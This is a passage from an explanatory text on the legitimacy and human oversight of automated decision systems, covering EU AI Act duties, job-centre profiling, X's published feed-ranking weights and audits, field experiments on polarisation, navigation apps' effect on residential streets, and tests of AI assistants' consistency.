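The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for credit, public benefits, migration and courts. Article 14 requires their makers to enable people to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 lets people significantly affected by a decision ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

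The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027 at the latest. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since amended the Act, so designers should take the starting dates from the amended text. The GDPR duties do not depend on those dates.

### Lawful and still open to objection

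A system can comply with the law and still lack legitimacy. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the job-centre profiling in 2018, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019. The main objection was the formal one that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the system could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The ministry could have met this objection by moving the list of data into a statute, but unemployed people would still have had no right to an explanation and no way to challenge their profile. The state's auditors had also found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, which moving the list would not have changed.

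*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) helps identify such gaps by distinguishing a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina, for example, directs its agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right. A superior may discipline an official who forgets to send the notice, but the person who should have received it cannot enforce the requirement.

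Governments can also withdraw such rights. In 2020 the United States government told its agencies to inventory their AI systems. A 2024 memorandum added notice, a right to opt out, human review and appeal. Its 2025 replacement kept the inventories, appeal and human oversight, but dropped notice and the right to opt out. An appeal is less useful to people who haven't been told that AI was involved.

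Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and public plans may lead people to trust a government before they have any binding way to challenge its decisions. They present this as a risk that researchers should test, and their evidence comes from documents and interviews with nine members of one state council. Their four questions for any rule are still useful: who is affected, what harm is being tracked, where can a person complain, and who has the authority to correct the result?

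### Duties while the system is in use

Someone must be able to depart from the advice. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) describes human intervention as requiring a person with the competence and authority to change the output. The Polish clerks formally had the authority but lacked the time, as their employer could have calculated. If a clerk sees 24 people in an eight-hour day, each gets 20 minutes. If a careful review takes 40 minutes, the clerk can review at most 12 cases a day, with no time left for the other 12. The office must hire more staff, or choose which cases get a careful review and admit that the others do not. It could choose those close to a threshold and a random sample of the rest.

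People also need to be able to appeal to someone other than the official who accepted the recommendation, preferably someone who decides without seeing that recommendation. In a system like Canada's, they should be able to complain about a long wait as well as a refusal. But an appeal cannot replace the first official's care. Green notes that people have to start an appeal themselves, after the decision has already harmed them, and many lack the means or the knowledge to do so.

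Monitoring has to cover the human check as well as the software. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously assess whether human control works, because ineffective oversight may make matters worse for the people affected. An office can withhold the recommendation in a random share of cases, as in Utah, and compare the decisions made with and without it. This takes many cases, because an office with 200 in each group would miss an effect as large as the one on Utah's bail decisions, from 80 to 72 percent, about half the time. A small office can instead insert test cases with deliberately wrong advice and count how many its staff catch, as long as no real person's case depends on them.

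The client should also decide before launch what would make it withdraw the system and who has the power to do so. Amsterdam stopped its welfare pilot when it could not rule out discrimination. In Poland, four in five job centres wanted the system changed, but nobody had agreed beforehand to act on such a finding. A job centre's rule might read, "We suspend profiling if reviewers change more than 10 percent of a random sample of profiles, or if they change one group's profiles twice as often as another's."

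Finally, a justification covers only the model and the use that people discussed. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm in important decisions, it should publish a written case for it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. Canada's model changes every three months, and a public review each time would be too burdensome. After routine retraining, staff could instead rerun the same tests and publish how many applications would move to another category. The department should have to make its case again if it wanted to add new data about applicants or use the model to flag applications for refusal.

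### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Tsoukiàs extends his comparison of automated systems with new drugs to licensing. An independent authority usually decides whether a drug may be sold and can later withdraw it, and he asks whether automated systems should need a similar certificate. The comparison is a good guide to testing, as the Utah trial shows. It had the same basic design as a drug trial and found that the advice had limited influence on judges, which could not have been learned by inspecting the score.

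The comparison with drug approval is weaker in other respects. A model may change every three months after approval, while a tablet stays the same. A system's effect also depends more on the office that uses it than a drug's effect depends on the hospital. AlgorithmWatch found that in some Polish job centres the computer in practice made the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader interview. A certificate based on a system's use in one office might therefore be a poor guide to its effect in another. Defendants also cannot refuse a risk score, whereas patients can usually refuse a drug.

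Approving drugs and certifying bail scores differ most in their aims. A medicines agency tests whether a drug lowers blood pressure safely, and few patients dispute that goal. An agency that certified bail scores would have to decide how many unnecessary detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime. Testing can inform that decision, but the decision belongs to a legislature that voters can remove.

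## Automated recommendations to the public

People who open a social media app or ask their phone for the quickest way home receive automated recommendations, often many times a day, and may not think of themselves as deciding anything. By contrast, a judge who receives a risk score has legal training, a case file and a higher court that can overrule the decision. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that app users have neither a dispatcher's practical experience nor a professional code to fall back on, and doubt that "decision-maker" is still the right word for them.

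### How a platform ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to examine because it has published much of its code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the version released in August 2026, describes how the software fills the "For You" feed:

1. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others that resemble what the user has recently engaged with.
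2. A model makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. They include the probability that this user will like the post, reply, copy its link, mute the author or report it, and how many seconds the user will look at it.
3. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the scores, for example to stop one author from filling the feed. It then selects 50 posts, drops those that fail a visibility check, shows 35 and fits in the advertisements.

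The third step is a weighted sum of probabilities, with a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. An increase of one percentage point in the probability of a reply therefore offsets a decrease of ten points in the probability of a like. The reply weight used to be 13.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

Suppose a user follows two accounts. One has posted a provocative remark about politics, and the other has posted a recipe. The predictions below are invented, and the weights are X's from August 2026, with the old reply weight for comparison.

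| Predicted action | Weight | Political remark | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% → 0.020 | 20% → 0.100 |
| Reply | 13.5 (old) | 6% → 0.810 | 1% → 0.135 |
| Reply | 5 (new) | 6% → 0.300 | 1% → 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0% → 0 | 1% → 0.200 |
| Click "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.5% → −0.216 | 0.1% → −0.043 |
| Score with the old reply weight | | 0.614 | 0.392 |
| Score with the new reply weight | | 0.104 | 0.307 |

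The remark ranks first with the old reply weight, and the recipe ranks first with the new one. The order changes at a weight of about 9.1. The model could be perfectly accurate in both cases, so better predictions would not determine which post should rank first.

The fourth step can reverse the order again. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. It also multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, the third by 0.4375, and so on down to 0.25. If the recipe comes from an author the user doesn't follow who has two higher-scoring posts in the pool, its score drops from 0.307 to 0.101, just below the remark's. Before this step, the order of two posts does not depend on any third post, because the model scores each candidate separately. This is the independence condition from voting theory, which X gives up in the fourth step for variety.

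A report has a weight of −234, which is 468 times the size of a like's. The formula applies this weight to the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny, and not to the number of reports. Some users misread the weights and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

### What the code leaves out

Outsiders could not have done this arithmetic with X's release of 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started from the finished feed in that release, about 615,000 lines of code, and traced each component back to whatever produced it. They sorted the components into four classes:

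| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II | The logic, but not the values in use | The discount for strangers' posts, with a default of 0.75 that X can override |
| III | Only a call to a hidden service or model | The labels that X's language model Grok attaches to posts |
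| IV | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts |

The components that filter out posts on X and rank the rest fell into the last two classes. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where the running code depends on something missing from the release. They also found 36 references to settings in leftover code from 2023 that no longer runs, which a careless auditor would have counted as further gaps.

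The weights published in August 2026 fill part of the gap, but they don't show why the model gives one user a 6 percent chance of replying. Users also can't confirm that X runs the published code unless outside reviewers compare it with the live system. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in July 2026 to allow this comparison.

Published weights also go out of date, and anyone who follows the changes has to compare ratios between weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the releases, Mick traces the weight of "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a release after 24 November, and concludes that the signal now lowers a post's score more. That is true compared with the week before, but the weight of a like had also risen since August, from 0.5 to 0.708, so a predicted "not interested" went from offsetting 86 predicted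 likes to offsetting 79.

The reasons for the weights are harder to find than the weights themselves. According to the code, rare actions need large weights to have any influence, which helps to explain why a copied link counts for more than a like. But the code leaves open what the total score should measure. A higher score could mean more advertising income, a longer visit or a more satisfied user, and these aims would justify different weights.

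### What people click on and what they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 American users' algorithmic feeds and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

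Overall, users wanted to see the tweets the algorithm selected slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The selected tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side (0.17). Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

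A platform could rank by stated preferences instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking about twenty tweets collected for each user and selecting the ten that the user most wanted to see. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side and fewer attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the problem largely disappeared.

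The simulation used only twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so it can't show what a platform would find among thousands of candidate tweets. But it does show that asking users what they would like to read is not a neutral fallback, because someone still has to decide whether a feed should confirm what users already think.

### Who the client is

For design purposes, the platform is the client, because it commissions the software, employs the analysts and sets the weights. Users are affected people who also supply the data, even though they ask for a feed every time they open the app. Advertisers provide much of the money, and their wishes can override the ranking. X's software, for example, rearranges posts after ranking them so that advertisements appear only next to suitable ones. Bellenguez and colleagues add that the software also serves "secondary objectives",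 such as collecting as much data as possible, which may not match what the user needs.

A platform can reply that users would leave if they objected. Continued use is some evidence of acceptance, since people do abandon services that annoy them. But someone who leaves a social network also loses contact with everyone who stays, and many users never choose a ranking. Of the X users whom Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited in 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), 76 percent had the algorithmic feed, which was the default. We can't tell from this figure how many of them liked that feed and how many had never looked for the setting.

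Milli's results on political tweets suggest that time spent on a feed is a poor substitute for asking users about it. An analyst who wants to know whether users accept a ranking could show them two feeds side by side, explain what each optimises, and let them choose without a default. This would still leave out the views of people who don't use the platform.

### Experiments that changed the feed

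Three field experiments have changed what people see on platforms they already use. Gauthier and colleagues paid users to keep either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used the same technique to test five new rankings on three platforms.

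| | Piccardi and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,256 on X | 4,965 on X | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X |
| Period | One week in summer 2024, after three days without changes | Seven weeks in summer 2023 | Up to six months around the 2024 US election |
| Feelings towards the other party, on a scale of 100 degrees | 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | No significant effect on polarization | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |
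| Other political views | Not the focus | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative after switching the algorithm on, no effect after switching it off | No significant effect on support for partisan violence |
| Use of the platform | No significant change | More engagement after switching the algorithm on | Per day, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit, 0.32 more on X |

In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, the extension either moved down an average of 85 hostile posts per user per day or added an average of 11. The effects were about equally large, so adding a few hostile posts may do as much harm as moving many down does good. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true warming in users' feelings could be between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees.

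Switching the algorithm off changed nothing, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on an opt-out. People who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following such accounts after leaving that feed, which would explain the lack of change. However, those who started on the chronological feed were a minority who may have differed from the rest, and X has changed its ranking since 2023.

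Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 degrees with about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. Their treatments also slightly worsened people's reported experiences of social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, even though they increased time spent on X. The experience index was not specific to X, so the two changes may not concern the same people. The results are still a reason not to treat time spent as a measure of satisfaction.

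Most of these effects are small for any one person, but analysts should not dismiss them, because a platform can apply a ranking to all its users and keep it running for years. The experiments also do not capture what happens when authors adapt. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) examines another kind of feedback, in which the audience's reactions change the ranking that later readers see. It reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that reward engagement increased polarization.

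### Side streets

Navigation apps affect people who have never installed them. Bellenguez and colleagues describe a "stacking effect". One driver who takes a short cut bothers nobody, but when a huge number of drivers follow the same advice, they cause trouble for residents and may force a town to pay for roadworks.

Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour use a main road that takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 100 cars an hour, so the trip takes each of them 20 minutes. A shortcut along a residential street takes 14 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 50 cars an hour. If an app shows everyone the shortcut, drivers switch to it until both routes take the same time, which is 18 minutes, with 200 cars an hour on the residential street.

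Every driver saves two minutes, including the 800 who stay on the main road, so a survey of the app's users would reveal no problem. The residents now have a car passing every 18 seconds, but the survey doesn't cover them and the app's objective includes only travel time.

The designer could limit the side street to 50 cars an hour. The main road would then take 19.5 minutes and the side street 15. Drivers' total travel time would be 1,275 minutes an hour higher than with the unlimited short cut, or 8.5 minutes for each of the 150 cars kept out of the street. Residents and drivers could argue about whether keeping those cars out justifies the extra travel time. They would also have to decide who gets the 50 faster trips, since the app could no longer give every driver the best route.

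In 2023, participants in a French summer school on the responsibility of algorithms spent several hours designing a more ethical navigation tool. Bellenguez and colleagues, who developed the exercise with Christine Solnon, report that the participants first discussed an article about the harm such tools do to towns and regions. They considered protecting privacy by detecting traffic jams from satellite images or combined phone signals instead of tracking individual drivers, which raised the question of cost. They also considered banning routes past schools and through densely populated areas to protect residents, and steering users towards shared cars or public transport. Some wanted to reduce travel altogether.

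The participants disagreed about which values came first, and this would have led them to different technical choices. They also had to work out when a shortest-path algorithm remains correct if travel times vary during the day, so the task combined ethical discussion with mathematics. Several computer science courses have adopted the exercise. Bellenguez and colleagues saw more awareness of hidden political questions but did not measure whether participants later designed anything differently.

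### Ways of earning legitimacy

X's releases are the best test of disclosure so far. They let outsiders refute the claim about 468 likes and notice when a weight changes. But Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that the code X published in January 2026 did not offer the kind of transparency researchers needed. Disclosure can also help people game the ranking. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* acknowledges this risk but rejects it as a reason for secrecy, since platforms can detect gaming and make their rankings more resistant to it. Mick reports that by November 2026 X had introduced labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X, predicted replies don't count for a post with that label.

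Another approach is to let users choose. DiResta and Kramer (2026) present MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that users can inspect and change, in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. This addresses the complaint that a company decides what people see. It does less for users who never open the settings, and if Gauthier and colleagues are right, the algorithm may still influence users who switch it off, through the accounts they follow. Individual choice also can't protect third parties, such as the residents along the fastest route a driver chooses.

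A third proposal, bridging-based ranking, promotes posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Stray and colleagues tested this most directly by replacing political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Neither this nor moving up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity had a statistically significant effect on polarization. Two other rankings reduced polarization significantly. One that also moved toxic posts down reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations, and one that added news from credible sources across the political spectrum reduced it by 0.044. All five estimates were reductions, so bridging may work too, but the evidence is better for moving toxic posts down and adding credible news.

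Bridging has its own problem as a source of legitimacy. A minority's justified complaint may appeal to only one side, and a ranking that rewards agreement would then place it low. In the experiment, researchers and expert judges chose the rankings, and the participants had consented. A platform that wanted to make millions of people feel warmer towards their opponents would have to explain who authorized it to do so.

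Bellenguez and colleagues hold that limits on mass tools are a political matter, which analysts have neither the training nor the mandate to decide. This is an argument for public deliberation. A panel of citizens could decide how many minutes drivers should give up to keep a car out of a side street, or whether a feed should favour replies. Himmelreich's objection that participation takes a lot of resources is weaker here than for a single school timetable, because one decision would apply to millions of feeds. But there is little evidence on how well such deliberation would work. The field experiments did not let users set the aims, and a summer school for people already interested in the subject is not a representative panel.

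### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of this compulsory for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bekavac and Mayer summarise the duties that matter for ranking. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language (Article 27) and offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling (Article 38). They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors (Articles 34 and 35). Regulators can demand an explanation of a system's design and logic, and approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks (Article 40). The Act does not mention source code, but does not exclude it from such requests either.

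The duty to assess risks goes furthest, because it covers harm to people who don't use the platform. But the list of risks has gaps. The European Commission has designated Google Maps as a very large platform, but the extra traffic its routes bring to a side street fits none of the categories well, unless someone can show that it damages residents' health.

The EU has taken enforcement action against X, but not yet over the merits of its ranking. SQ Magazine's *X open sources feed algorithm* (2026) mentions an EU fine of $140 million, which the Commission imposed in December 2025 over paid verification badges, the register of advertisements and researchers' access to data. Bekavac and Mayer (November 2026) note that the Commission has opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok in the EU. A fine for withholding data can make later criticism better informed, but it does not establish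 what a legitimate ranking would look like.

### Assistants that advise on anything

X already uses Grok to label, moderate and rank posts, and Meta's chief executive has said the company is merging language models with its recommendation systems. Many people also consult these models directly.

AI assistants advise people on many subjects. A 17-year-old may ask one whether to leave school for a job, and the answer has to balance income, interest in the work and the parents' wishes. X's formula at least contains a number for each reaction, but the assistant's answer has no list of criteria, no weights and no stated rule for combining them. Developers publish general principles and train their models partly on people's ratings of sample answers, but a principle such as "be helpful and honest" does not determine how much the parents' wishes should count.

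The training can also combine people's values in a way that nobody chose. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer blunt advice and 40 prefer gentle advice. A model trained to give the answer that most raters prefer will be blunt with everyone. This is majority rule, but no one considered what it would mean for the 40. The developer can solve this case by letting users set the tone, but users can only adjust the values they notice.

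Asking an assistant for advice is different from following the advice or checking it. Researchers could measure how well people check advice by giving informed volunteers a series of answers, some with harmless planted errors, and counting how many errors they catch. The result would probably depend on the topic, because a teenager can easily test a recipe but may need years to find out whether leaving school was a mistake.

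### Which checks are still possible

Mass use makes some of the earlier checks harder and others easier:

| Check | Social media feed | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Are important options missing? | Only the platform sees the full pool of candidates | Users can ask for more options, but there is no complete list |
| Which axioms does the method satisfy? | Outsiders can prove this for published formulas | Tests can reveal violations but cannot rule them out |
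| Do the weights express the intended trade-offs? | Yes, if the platform publishes both the weights and its aims | There are no explicit weights to examine |
| Do the data measure what matters? | Surveys can compare engagement with stated preferences | Experts can judge a sample of answers |
| How easily does the recommendation change? | The platform can vary the weights and count changes in order | Anyone can reword a question and ask again |
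| Can someone reproduce a past result? | Only if the platform keeps the model, weights and candidates | Only if the developer keeps the model, settings and conversation |
| Has everyone affected had a say? | No, only a sample can | No, only a sample can |

A tester can check an assistant for independence without access to its code. The tester describes two job offers, in Lyon and Grenoble, and asks which is better, then asks again in a new conversation with a third offer, in Paris, added. If the assistant recommended Lyon the first time and now ranks Grenoble above it, the third offer may have changed the order of the first two. Assistants can give different answers to the same question, so the tester has to repeat both versions and compare how often Lyon ranks above Grenoble in each.

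If the tester tries 300 different pairs of this kind and finds no reversal, the true reversal rate for similar questions is probably below 1 percent. A rate of 1 percent would produce at least one reversal in 95 out of 100 such tests. This is useful evidence about job offers but not about medical advice, and someone has to repeat the test if the developer replaces the model, which may happen as soon as next month.
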